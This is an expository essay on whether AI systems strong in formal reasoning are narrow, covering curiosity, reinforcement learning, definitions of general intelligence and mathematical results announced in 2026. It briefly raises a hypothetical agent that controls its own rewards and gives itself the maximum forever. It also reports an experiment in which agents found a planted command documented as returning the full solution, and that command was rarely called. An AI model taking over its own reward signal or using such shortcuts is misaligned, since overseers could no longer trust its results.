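# Narrow superhuman AI and general intelligence: do systems strong in formal reasoning lack curiosity, learning from exploration and goals of their own?

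## The claim, and the background needed to judge it

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have long divided systems into narrow and general ones. A narrow system is competent only within a limited, specified range of tasks. The usual example is a chess program that beats every grandmaster and can do nothing else. General intelligence means competence, or the ability to acquire it, across a very wide range of tasks, though the people who define the term disagree about how wide. For decades the distinction was easy to apply in practice. It became harder with large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text, which write essays, repair software and in 2026 began to settle famous open problems in mathematics. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, reports that in November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, proved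 the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, with the company's model Claude.

Some researchers and commentators hold that AI systems strong in formal reasoning are still narrow. They say these systems lack curiosity, learn little by exploring and pursue only the goals people give them.

### The argument

Set out in steps, the claim runs as follows.

1. Some AI systems exceed humans in formal reasoning: reasoning towards a stated goal under fixed rules, where a result can be checked.
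2. Formal tasks hand the solver the problem, the rules and the test of success.
3. The same systems lack curiosity (a tendency to seek information for its own sake), learning from exploration (acting in order to find out how something works, at the cost of immediate reward) and open-ended goals (goals that a system sets for itself and keeps renewing).
4. General intelligence requires curiosity, learning from exploration and open-ended goals.

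Therefore the systems are narrow.

Published versions tend to state two or three of these premises and leave the rest unstated. *Bridging the Gap* (2025) states most bluntly what is missing, saying that today's systems "cannot initiate exploration, form new goals, or revise existing objectives" unless someone outside instructs them to. Riemer and Peter (2026), in *AI is failing ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’*, contrast humans, who learn continuously and have "intentions, needs and goals", with language models, which "don't really learn".

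The conclusion follows from premises 3 and 4 alone, if one also grants that whatever is not general is narrow. The first two premises address the objection that a system able to prove the Riemann hypothesis must be generally intelligent. According to premise 2, such a proof doesn't require the missing capacities. Refuting premise 2 therefore doesn't by itself refute the conclusion, and the first two premises alone give no reason to believe it.

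Premise 1 needs to claim only that some systems beat people on some hard formal problems, which is true. It does not require models to be better than all humans at all aspects of mathematics. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) wrote in August that they still did not seem to be, days after the AI company OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems. He reasoned that if they were, their speed would have produced many more results. That reason is now weaker, because by October OpenAI had released more than 300 further results.

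For premise 2, the astrophysicist Adam Frank (2026), in *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?*, points out that humans gave the machines both the problems and the history of earlier work on them. He compares mathematics to chess, where rules fix which moves are legal. NYU's *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game* describes research that treats programming in the same way, as a game with clear rules, well-defined goals and immediate feedback from tests. The columnist Gautam Mukunda (2026), in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, lists coding, mathematics and weather forecasting as the fields that AI has changed, and attributes this to ample training data, rapid feedback and clear right and wrong answers. Weather forecasting is not formal, because no checker can certify a forecast from rules and it has to be compared with the weather that follows. This suggests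 that a quick, clear test may matter more than fixed rules.

Support for premise 4 often comes from observations of children. In MIT's *What children can teach us about building better AI*, the cognitive scientist Laura Schulz observes that babies choose what to look at and, as soon as they can act, pursue their own goals and problems. For example, a toddler may put clothespins on a cat without any adult suggesting it. This is good evidence about how human intelligence begins, but it cannot settle whether every general intelligence has to begin or continue that way.

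An imaginary case helps to distinguish the terms. A language model runs a simulated workshop, where its job is to sort screws by size. An unlabelled box with a lever and three lamps sits on the bench. When someone asks what the box does, the model pulls the lever, notes which lamps light, guesses the rule, tests the guess and gets the rule right. When nobody asks, it sorts screws and never touches the box. Judging whether this model lacks curiosity requires a rough understanding of what happens when a language model acts.

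### Prediction, weights and context

A language model is a program that takes in text and calculates the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. A token is a word, a piece of a word or some other symbol. To write, the model picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and calculates again. The numbers that determine how it turns text into probabilities are its weights, and a large model has many billions of them.

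A model's weights start out random, and training by prediction sets them. A training program feeds the model a piece of text, compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made that token more probable. It repeats this for an enormous number of pieces of text.

Bhatia (2026) did this on a small scale in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, using the 15 puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. He devised a language of 17 symbols: one for each tile, one for the empty square and a full stop. Each sentence gives the starting board in 16 symbols, then the number of each tile moved, then a full stop once the board is in order. A conventional algorithm solved a million random boards, producing a million training sentences. Before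 training, most of the model's moves were physically impossible. Afterwards it solved 99.9 percent of random boards, and on 2,996 of 3,000 test boards it reproduced the algorithm's moves exactly. It could not have memorised the answers, since the puzzle has more than ten trillion arrangements.

Then Bhatia gave it a board one move away from completion. The model played a few moves and lost by trying to slide a tile that could not move. It also failed on a board that was already solved, and it had assigned its first wrong moves probabilities of over 97 percent. Random boards are almost never that easy (about one in three million lies within 20 moves of the solution), so the training sentences contained almost no examples of such boards. A tiny model trained only on puzzle solutions is poor evidence about the abilities of a large one. But both are trained by the same kind of method, which involves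 no exploration. The model imitated recorded moves, without ever sliding a tile to see what would happen, and did well on the kinds of boards that were common in the record.

After training, a model's weights normally stay fixed. During use, the context changes, which is the text the model works from when it produces its next output. We can write the calculation as p(next token | context), where the weights are constants inside p. In the workshop, the model pulls the lever, the words "left lamp lit" enter the context, and the model uses them in its next prediction. If someone clears the context and has stored nothing elsewhere, the knowledge is lost, because the weights are the same as they were before the model encountered the box.

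Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) build their case on this fact in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*. They argue that when an agent acts and reads the results, it changes the inputs to the calculation but not the calculation itself. They concede that predictions get more accurate as relevant observations accumulate in the context, and that interaction drives this improvement. Riemer and Peter's remark that models "don't really learn" is therefore right about the weights of a model in use but too strong as a description of its behaviour within a single session.

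### Rewards, agents and harnesses

Developers also train models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a scoring procedure gives the attempt a number, called the reward, and the training program changes the weights so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more probable and attempts like the low-scoring ones less so. The method requires only a way to tell better attempts from worse, so nobody has to write out a correct solution for the model to imitate.

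A reward is verifiable when an automatic check produces it. A proof checker such as Lean accepts or rejects a proof, and a test suite runs software and lists the tests that failed. Formal tasks are easy to train on because they allow checks like these, which take little computation and can run millions of times. This partly explains why the best results have come in the fields that premise 2 describes.

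Reinforcement learning complicates premise 3, because the model learns from its own actions by trial and error, and its weights do change. Amayuelas and colleagues reply that standard reinforcement learning updates the weights between training episodes, before deployment, and not when the model meets something new. What training rewards also matters. If the workshop model had been rewarded only for sorting screws, pulling levers would have used up time and brought no reward, so training would have made it pull levers less often, regardless of what it could do with a lever if asked.

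A language model alone only produces text. It becomes an agent when software, called the harness, connects it to an environment in which it can act. The harness gives the model observations, carries out its actions and controls what it can remember. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer and colleagues, 2026) uses "harness" more narrowly, for the part that sets up the environment and scores the result. It calls the loop of prompts and history the "scaffold" and the commands available to the model the "tools". The broader definition includes all three.

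A harness can create what looks like a trait of the model. If the workshop's harness deletes each day's observations, the agent will have to rediscover the same lever every morning. Engländer and colleagues found that when they removed a file-editing tool and left agents with only a command line, the agents followed up unexpected finds roughly twice as often, even though the models' weights were the same.

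### Four meanings of "lacks"

To say that a system lacks curiosity may mean, first, that it *cannot* investigate. This is a claim about capability, or what a system can do when asked. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) separates competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is showing it. Because a system can have a capability without showing it, success is stronger evidence than failure. If the workshop model works out one unfamiliar box after another on request, it has the capability, at least for boxes of that difficulty. If it fails, it may lack the capability, or the request may have been badly worded, or the harness may not have kept the information it needed.

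Lacking curiosity may instead mean that the system *does not tend to* investigate. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines capabilities as what a subject can do and propensities as what it tends to do. The battery covers 28 propensities, including intrinsic motivation and openness to new experiences. On this reading, the workshop model does lack curiosity, because it never touches the box when left to itself.

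Propensities also differ from capabilities in how they affect test results. In a standard model, the chance of success is σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the subject's ability, b is the difficulty of the task, a is the sharpness of the transition from failure to success, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, so more ability never lowers the chance of success. For a propensity, *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) multiplies two such curves, σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ)), and rescales the product so that it peaks at 1. Here θ is the strength of the tendency, and success is likely only when θ lies between b₁ and b₂. The paper's example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50 percent chance of $30 and a 1 percent chance of $500. The middle option is worth most on average ($15, against $10 and $5). Reckless and overcautious subjects both miss it,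 though they may be able to do the calculation. Curiosity plausibly has such a band too. An agent that stops to examine every object in the workshop will never finish the screws, so a claim that a system has too little curiosity should specify the task or range of tasks for which it is too little.

Writers easily move between saying that a system "cannot" do something and saying that it "does not tend to". Engländer and colleagues first define environmental curiosity as a "capability" to recognise and investigate unexpected but relevant observations, then a few pages later as a "tendency" to do so. Their main experiment measures the tendency. In one set of everyday digital tasks, they planted a command whose documentation stated that it returned the complete solution. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, a 2025 model, came across that documentation in 97.54 percent of runs and called the command in 0.53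 percent. This is close to a real-life version of the strange device. The model could certainly have typed the command, but it is less clear why it did not, since leaving an answer key alone might reflect something other than a lack of curiosity.

A third meaning is that the system has *no mechanism* for curiosity, that is, nothing in it that selects actions because of what they would teach. Amayuelas and colleagues mean this when they write that current agents "do not explore curiously; they explore stochastically", or by chance. They imagine two agents studying a new material. One generates a variety of hypotheses and tests them in arbitrary order. The other predicts how each possible experiment would turn out under each hypothesis and runs the most informative one. Only the second has the mechanism, but an onlooker might not be able to tell them apart for some time. So the workshop model's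 good work on request doesn't show whether it has the mechanism. It may have picked its lever pulls for what they would reveal, or it may have followed a pattern common in its training text. If a system's parts can be inspected, its design can settle whether the mechanism is there. Where the relevant computation may be hidden inside the weights, Amayuelas and colleagues say that curiosity "has not been demonstrated", which is a weaker claim than saying it is absent.

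Finally, the word may mean that the system has *no inner experience* of curiosity. Riemer and Peter come close to this when they write that "there's nothing underneath" a language model's language, though the phrase could equally be about mechanism. Experiments on behaviour and analyses of design can help show whether a system can investigate, whether it tends to and whether it has a mechanism for doing so, but not whether it feels anything. Felt curiosity matters to the argument only if general intelligence requires feeling, which would need a separate argument.

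Premise 4 has to use the same meaning as premise 3, whichever meaning is chosen. Evidence that models seldom investigate unasked doesn't show that they lack the ability to investigate, so it can't be combined with a premise that general intelligence requires that ability. The workshop example shows where the real disagreement lies. Suppose the owner adds "look into anything odd" to the model's instructions, and the model then examines every strange device it comes across. A critic of the argument will say that if the model needed only one more sentence to be generally intelligent, it was hardly narrow before. A defender will answer that the model is acting on the owner's curiosity rather than its own.

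## What makes a system narrow or general

Whether general intelligence requires curiosity, exploration and self-set goals depends on how it is defined, and researchers disagree on the definition. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, examined the claim that current models are already artificial general intelligence (AGI) because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Evidence from 2024 and 2025 supported the claim under definitions based on performance, but not under those based on psychological testing or efficient learning. It was inconclusive under definitions based on economic value.

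Four systems are useful for comparing the definitions. The first is a chess engine such as Stockfish. The second is AlphaZero, a method DeepMind developed in 2017 for making game players. Given the rules of a board game, it uses self-play to produce a strong player of that game alone. The third is a hypothetical prover that writes proofs for the checker Lean better than any mathematician, but can't read or write anything except Lean. The fourth is a frontier language model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day, such as a leading version of Claude.

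### Performance across all environments

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". To make this exact, they borrow the set-up of reinforcement learning. The agent and its environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, and the agent answers with an action. An agent can be any rule at all for choosing the next action from the history so far. Its universal intelligence is

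Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

Here π is the agent and E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so simple environments count most. Legg and Hutter justify this weighting by Occam's razor. They argue that many hypotheses usually fit what an agent has seen, and that an intelligent agent prefers the simplest, so a good measure should on average favour agents that do so.

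A toy version with three environments and invented numbers shows the effect. The first environment is a game that rewards the player for pressing the left button. The second, which Legg and Hutter also use, rewards the player whenever a move differs from the one before. The third is chess.

| Environment | K (bits) | Weight | Chess specialist's reward | Simple learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
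| Press left | 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Alternate | 3 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Chess | 10 | 0.001 | 1 | 0 |
| Weighted total | | | 0.001 | 0.275 |

The simple learner, which only keeps statistics on its last few moves, scores about 280 times as high as a perfect chess player. The gap would be wider in the real sum, because describing chess takes far more than ten bits. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, below an agent that only records which action brought the most reward after each observation.

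The Lean prover and each player that AlphaZero produces do about as well as Deep Blue. The AlphaZero method does little better, because it needs someone to supply the rules and these environments don't provide them. A frontier language model connected to the games through text should score far higher than all of these, since it can pick up simple patterns from its context. Its fixed weights don't lower its score, because an agent here is only a rule from histories to actions, so learning within a session counts in full.

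Exploration raises an agent's score on this measure through the reward it eventually brings. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per turn with an explorer that spends 80 turns trying things out, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1.0 per turn. After 100 turns the explorer has earned 36 to the other agent's 90 or so, but after 1,000 turns it leads 936 to 900.

The measure has two practical weaknesses. Nobody can calculate it exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment, and Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, accept that building a test from it is not straightforward. K also depends on the programming language used for the descriptions, and Legg and Hutter admit that changing the language can change how two agents compare. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025)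 raises a deeper objection. It welcomes the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for the weights. However, anyone who drops those weights needs others, because infinitely many environments cannot all be weighted equally.

### Efficiency in acquiring skill

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet argues that performance is the wrong thing to measure. Developers can achieve high performance by building in knowledge of the task or by supplying unlimited training data. Given enough examples, a lookup table that finds the nearest stored case can master any video game. When a person plays chess well, we can infer general ability, because nobody is born knowing chess and the person must have used a general capacity to learn it. We can't infer the same about a machine that acquired its skill in another way.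 Chollet gives the same answer to the complaint that critics raise their standard for intelligence each time AI meets it.

He therefore defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking account of what the system knew beforehand, how much experience it needed and how far it had to generalise. Roughly, each task contributes

value of the task × skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience),

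and the system's intelligence is the average over the tasks in scope. Priors measure how much of a solution the system already contained at the start. Experience measures how much relevant new information it received while learning. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that remains to be found by someone who has both the initial system and the simplest program that did perfectly in training. Suppose two systems reach a skill of 0.9 on a task of difficulty 0.5 and value 1. If the priors and experience of one add up to 0.3, it scores 0.45 ÷ 0.3 = 1.5. If those of the other add up to 0.9, it scores 0.5, a third as much for the same final skill.

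Chollet also separates the process that acquires a skill from the product that has it. He calls the process the intelligent system and the product a "skill program". The chess engine is a skill program, and the intelligence behind it belonged to its engineers. The same is true of the Lean prover if it no longer learns. Each finished AlphaZero player is also a skill program, but the training method that produced it is an intelligent system whose scope is board games. In 2019 Chollet knew of no use of that method outside board games.

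Taken literally, the formula gives almost no credit for proving theorems, because Chollet measures difficulty by the length of programs and ignores how long they run. A very short program can prove every provable statement by trying one string of symbols after another until the checker accepts. It works on new theorems just as it does on practice ones, so by this definition the task involves no generalisation, even though the search could outlast the universe. That would make premise 2 true for formal reasoning in general, but a human mathematician's proofs would get no credit either. Chollet mentions that one could add computing time to the measure, which would avoid this result.

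The formula counts whatever a frontier language model absorbed in training as priors, so the model gets little credit for solving a problem much like those in its training text and a lot for learning an unfamiliar task from a few examples. Chollet's ARC tests are designed to measure that ability, and the latest, ARC-AGI-3, requires the solver to work out the rules of an unfamiliar environment.

He treats generality as a matter of degree. Local generalisation means handling new cases of a known task. Broad generalisation means handling unforeseen situations across a whole field, such as household work. Extreme generalisation means handling entirely new tasks across a wide range of fields. He calls this "generality" when the range is that of human experience.

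### Comparison with human abilities

Other definitions compare AI systems with people. In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a grid that rates systems on performance and generality. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes them as defining performance as how a system compares with humans on a given task, and generality as the range of tasks on which it reaches a target level. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) lists the upper levels of performance. A competent system matches the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an expert system the 90th and a virtuoso system the 99th, while a superhuman system exceeds everyone. A system must reach a level on most tasks to count as general at that level.

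The grid has a place for systems that are both superhuman and narrow. A version in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) puts Stockfish, AlphaZero and the protein-structure program AlphaFold there, and the Lean prover would belong there too. Someone can therefore accept premise 1 of the argument, that some systems exceed humans in formal reasoning, and call those systems narrow without contradiction. The grid does not make Chollet's distinction between AlphaZero's method and the players it produces, because Morris and colleagues judge systems by what they can do and not by how they do it, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026).

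Language models are harder to place. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel report that systems of about 2024 reached only the lowest general level, "Emerging AGI", and Aguilera Briones reads the grid the same way. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) instead interprets it as classing current systems as narrow, at the competent level. All these placements are based on models older than those of late 2026, so they can't establish where a frontier model belongs now. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also object that the grid divides generality into only two categories, and they propose five degrees instead. With two categories, a prover that learned to write software and read contracts might stay in the same one.

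In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and 32 co-authors proposed a more detailed comparison that scores AI systems on ten cognitive abilities. They count a system as AGI if its abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. The ten abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists use to classify human abilities into a general factor, broad abilities and specific skills. According to Aguilera Briones, the models Hendrycks's team tested were strong on tasks that drew on dense knowledge but critically deficient at storing long-term memories. That weakness is consistent with weights that stay fixed in use. Software that saves notes between sessions might lessen it, but the notes count only if one is testing the whole system rather than the model alone.

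Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, take the second option, though they concede that the intelligence attributed to a model will then depend on the harness around it. Their framework, a successor to the Google DeepMind grid, has ten faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking), executive functions, problem solving and social cognition. For each faculty, they propose giving unpublished tests to the AI and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then calculating what share of those adults the AI outperforms. They regard a score below the human median on any one faculty as a significant weakness.

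How well an AI rates on a task depends on which people it is compared with. Morris and colleagues compare AI with skilled adults, and an AI could fall below the median of that group while still beating the median adult with a secondary education.

### Jagged profiles

Scoring ten abilities separately can reveal weaknesses that don't show in the average. A system that scores 70 percent on every ability has the same average as one that scores 100 percent on seven and zero on three, but the zeros could make the second system useless for most jobs. Researchers call such an uneven profile jagged.

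In *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026), Melanie Mitchell uses the term for a finer unevenness, where a system does very well on some problems but fails on others that look similar to a person. Her example comes from tests by Apple researchers, which she dates to 2025. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and double Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The kiwis' size doesn't affect the total, which is 190. Every model tested did substantially worse when such irrelevant details were added. These were older models, so the result illustrates jaggedness but is weaker evidence of how common it is now.

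A person's skill at one thing often predicts skill at similar things, but Mitchell argues that this doesn't hold for AI. If she is right, proving the Riemann hypothesis would be weaker evidence about a model's other abilities than about a mathematician's. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she calls AI an "alien intelligence" and recommends testing it with methods that psychologists developed for babies and animals.

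Mitchell suggests that jaggedness arises from how language models learn. Humans are curious and constantly intervene in the world, she writes, whereas a language model passively predicts text and has no desires of its own. But uneven training examples can produce the same pattern. Bhatia's puzzle model failed on nearly finished boards because its training data contained almost none of them. The two explanations are compatible. The model would have encountered these easy boards if it had sought out positions it handled badly, or if someone had added them to its training data.

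A system can work across a wide range of tasks and still have gaps, so a jagged system isn't necessarily narrow. People have gaps too, which has led some researchers to reject humans as the standard for generality.

### The objection that humans are not general either

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that human intelligence is specialised for the tasks on which survival depended, and that it seems general to us because we cannot perceive our own blind spots. They note that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player in history, plays badly compared with an ordinary chess program. Chollet similarly observes that people are good at finding a short route through a set of points but very poor at finding the longest, and that they can pack shapes in two dimensions but not in four. He still calls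 human intelligence general "in a limited sense", a phrase Goldfeder and colleagues consider a contradiction.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view the brain is general because, with enough time, memory and data, it could learn anything computable. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. The two sides disagree partly because one is judging what is possible in principle and the other what is possible in practice. Carlsen's case partly supports both, since he will never match the program but did master a game that evolution had not prepared him for.

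Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that complete generality is impossible. They cite the "No Free Lunch" theorem, under which any two optimisation methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. They add that a finite supply of energy spread over infinitely many tasks leaves nothing for each. Legg and Hutter had already replied to the theorem in 2007, arguing that it assumes all problems count equally, whereas their measure gives simple environments more weight. The same reply weakens the point about energy, because an agent need not divide its effort evenly when a limited set of simple environments carries most of the weight.

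Goldfeder and colleagues propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence" in place of AGI. A system has it if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans cannot do. They would measure how quickly a system learns new tasks and how wide a range of tasks it can learn. This avoids an endless checklist of skills, but they do not settle which tasks count as useful or how to compare a system that learns ten tasks in an hour each with one that learns a thousand in a week each.

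Their objection also affects the argument about narrow AI. If humans are specialised too, calling these systems narrow doesn't distinguish them from us, unless it means "narrower than humans".

### The four systems compared

| Definition | Chess engine | AlphaZero | Lean-only prover | Frontier language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance across all environments | Very low | Very low for each player, low for the method | Very low | Much higher, but no one can compute the value |
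| Efficiency in acquiring skill | A product of intelligence | The method is intelligent within board games | A product, unless it still learns | Wide scope, with little credit for tasks close to its training |
| Performance and generality grid | Superhuman, narrow | Superhuman, narrow | Superhuman, narrow | Emerging AGI, on the commoner reading of older models |
| Ten human abilities | Almost none | Almost none | Strong in mathematics at most | Broad but jagged in 2025 |
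| Speed and range of adaptation | Does not adapt | The method adapts, to board games | Does not adapt outside Lean | Depends on how fast it learns new tasks |

The definitions agree that the chess engine and the prover are narrow. They disagree about AlphaZero because some concern what a system can do and others what it can learn to do. The frontier language model is not fully general under several of the definitions, but it has little in common with the chess engine under any of them. This exposes a weakness in the argument that a system is narrow because it lacks certain capacities, since the argument assumes that anything not general is narrow. If generality comes in degrees, as Chollet holds and as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also hold, a system can be neither narrow nor general.

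### Curiosity and self-set goals in the definitions

None of the five definitions in the table requires curiosity. Legg and Hutter answer the complaint that they leave out creativity, emotion and consciousness by saying that such qualities matter to them only so far as they affect performance. Curiosity would count in the same way, as one possible cause of the explorer's higher reward. Chollet writes in a footnote that a ten-year-old who had learned only what brought in the most candy would be badly prepared for later life, and that curiosity often drives the games and apparently useless learning that prepare children better. This is a reason to expect curiosity to help a learner, but his formula would give the same score to a system that prepared itself equally well in some other way.

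Goals of the system's own are almost as rare. In Legg and Hutter's set-up, the environment issues the rewards, which define the goal. They consider moving the rewards inside the agent, as pain is inside a person, but an agent with full control over its own rewards could give itself the maximum forever, which they compare to taking drugs. Chollet assumes that the system aims to produce skilled programs and does not model why it has that aim. Goldfeder and colleagues propose that usefulness determines which tasks matter, but they leave others to say what is useful.

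Of the recent frameworks, the one by Burnell and colleagues comes closest to covering curiosity and goals of a system's own. It includes setting and maintaining goals under executive functions, and generating new hypotheses and experiments under problem solving. But it covers only capabilities and leaves propensities to other research, so a model that could set a sensible goal when asked, and never did so unasked, might pass.

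Some other definitions include self-direction more clearly. Burnell and colleagues note that the 2007 book *Artificial General Intelligence* required "autonomous self-control" and the ability to solve problems unknown when the system was built. *A Matter of Time* (2026) extends Chollet's measure to living things. It divides the gain in competence by the data, energy, development and time required, then multiplies the result by a term for how well the system maintains the conditions of its own existence. Staying in existence is a goal that nobody else has to supply. A prover that depends entirely on its operators would score poorly on that measure, even if its proofs were very good.

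Premise 4 is therefore not true by definition under any of the five main accounts. Its defenders must either adopt a definition that includes self-direction and explain why it is the right one, or show that systems without curiosity and goals of their own will fail at some of the tasks that count toward generality under the other definitions.

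## What AI's mathematical results show about formal reasoning

A prover that can write only Lean is narrow by every definition compared above. To judge whether the systems that proved the theorems of 2026 resemble that prover, we need to know how developers train them, what they proved and what else they can do.

### Training a model to prove theorems

Companies disclose little about how they train their strongest models, but the general method is public. They use reinforcement learning, with a proof checker supplying the reward. The model tries to prove each statement several times, and its attempts differ because it picks each token partly by chance.

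Suppose the model writes eight attempts and the checker accepts two. An accepted proof earns a reward of 1 and a rejected one earns 0, so the average reward is 0.25. One common version of the method subtracts that average from each reward to get an advantage, Aᵢ = rᵢ − 0.25, and changes the weights in proportion to

Σ Aᵢ · ∇ log p(proof i | problem).

The term ∇ log p is the direction in which the weights must move to make that proof more probable. Each accepted proof moves the weights in its own direction with a strength of 0.75, and each rejected proof moves them against its own direction with a strength of 0.25. If the checker rejects all eight proofs or accepts all eight, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Training therefore needs problems that the model solves only some of the time.

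Automatic checking enlarges that supply. A model that succeeds once in a hundred tries has about an 8 percent chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts, but is almost certain to in a thousand. A thousand attempts are practical if a program checks them, but not if an expert has to read each one. Howlett (2026) reports in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* that the organisers of First Proof, a test of ten research problems, paid specialists to spend two days at Harvard grading the answers of four AI systems. Even that was fast, since reviewing a typical proof takes half a year or more, and experts could not provide millions of such verdicts for training a model.

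The automatic check matters most during training. A trained model can also write proofs in ordinary mathematical language for people to read. The first famous result of 2026 was written this way.

### Five results

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. A row of points gives n − 1 pairs and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős found a better arrangement by shrinking the grid. For example, 65 equals both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², so each point well inside the grid has 16 others at distance √65. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 gives each such point 16 neighbours at distance 1 instead of four. Using 1,105, which has one more suitable prime factor, gives 32 neighbours. The best choices give n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs for some constant c. The term c/log log n falls towards zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could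 do essentially better.

*An OpenAI model has disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry* (OpenAI, 2026) announced in May that an internal model had found arrangements of n points with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs at unit distance, for some fixed δ > 0 and infinitely many n. *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (Sawin, 2026) improved the argument and showed that δ can be 0.014.

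Nine mathematicians assessed the proof in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom, Gowers and colleagues, 2026). Points on a grid correspond to Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi where a and b are whole numbers. Arul Shankar explains that Erdős used more and more primes in this one number system, whereas the model kept the primes fixed and used an infinite sequence of larger number systems. Number theorists already knew how to build such sequences, but applying them to a question about points in the plane was new.

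The Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller posed in 1939, states that if a polynomial map from n complex variables to n complex variables has a Jacobian determinant that is a non-zero constant, then a polynomial map reverses it (Terence Tao, *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, 2026). The determinant measures how the map stretches space near each point, and where it isn't zero, the map can be reversed near that point. For instance, (x, y) → (x + y², y) has determinant 1 everywhere, and (x, y) → (x − y², y) reverses it.

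In July Levent Alpöge announced a three-dimensional map that is a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed it with the proof checker Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. They note that Alpöge credited the mathematician Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and the model Claude Fable with work leading to the map. The map itself was the new contribution. Checking it took far less effort than finding it, because refuting the conjecture only requires showing that the map's Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant and that two inputs give the same output.

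The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for settling whether a smooth flow can break down by reaching infinite speed in a finite time. Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI started about 10,000 agents on the problem on 28 August and had an answer within 88 hours. The answer was that the flow can break down, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) puts the computing cost at $15 million or more. He adds that the case without an outside force is still open, and that the parties dispute who contributed what but agree that the whole approach came from the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

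Bernhard Riemann's 1859 hypothesis implies that the number of primes up to x differs from a standard estimate by at most a constant multiple of √x · log x. For example, there are 78,498 primes below a million, and the estimate is about 130 too high. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how Alpöge and Claude proved the hypothesis. Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the work. Two organisations that maintain Lean and its library of mathematics endorsed the proof the day after he released it. It is hard for outsiders to tell what is new in the argument, because the proof is about 17 million lines of code. Romero's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics* (2026) reports that Alpöge tried to produce a readable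 version and got more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop".

A disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture appeared in December. The conjecture, which descends from a question Henri Poincaré asked in 1904, was that any smooth space that can be continuously deformed into the four-dimensional sphere also matches it smoothly, without creases. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) describes six OpenAI papers that construct exceptions, known as exotic spheres, and a Lean proof that at least one exists. Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, notes that the papers reach the result by two routes. The Lean proof follows one of them, and the other carries out a programme that Morrison, Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich helped to develop, using tools they had defined.

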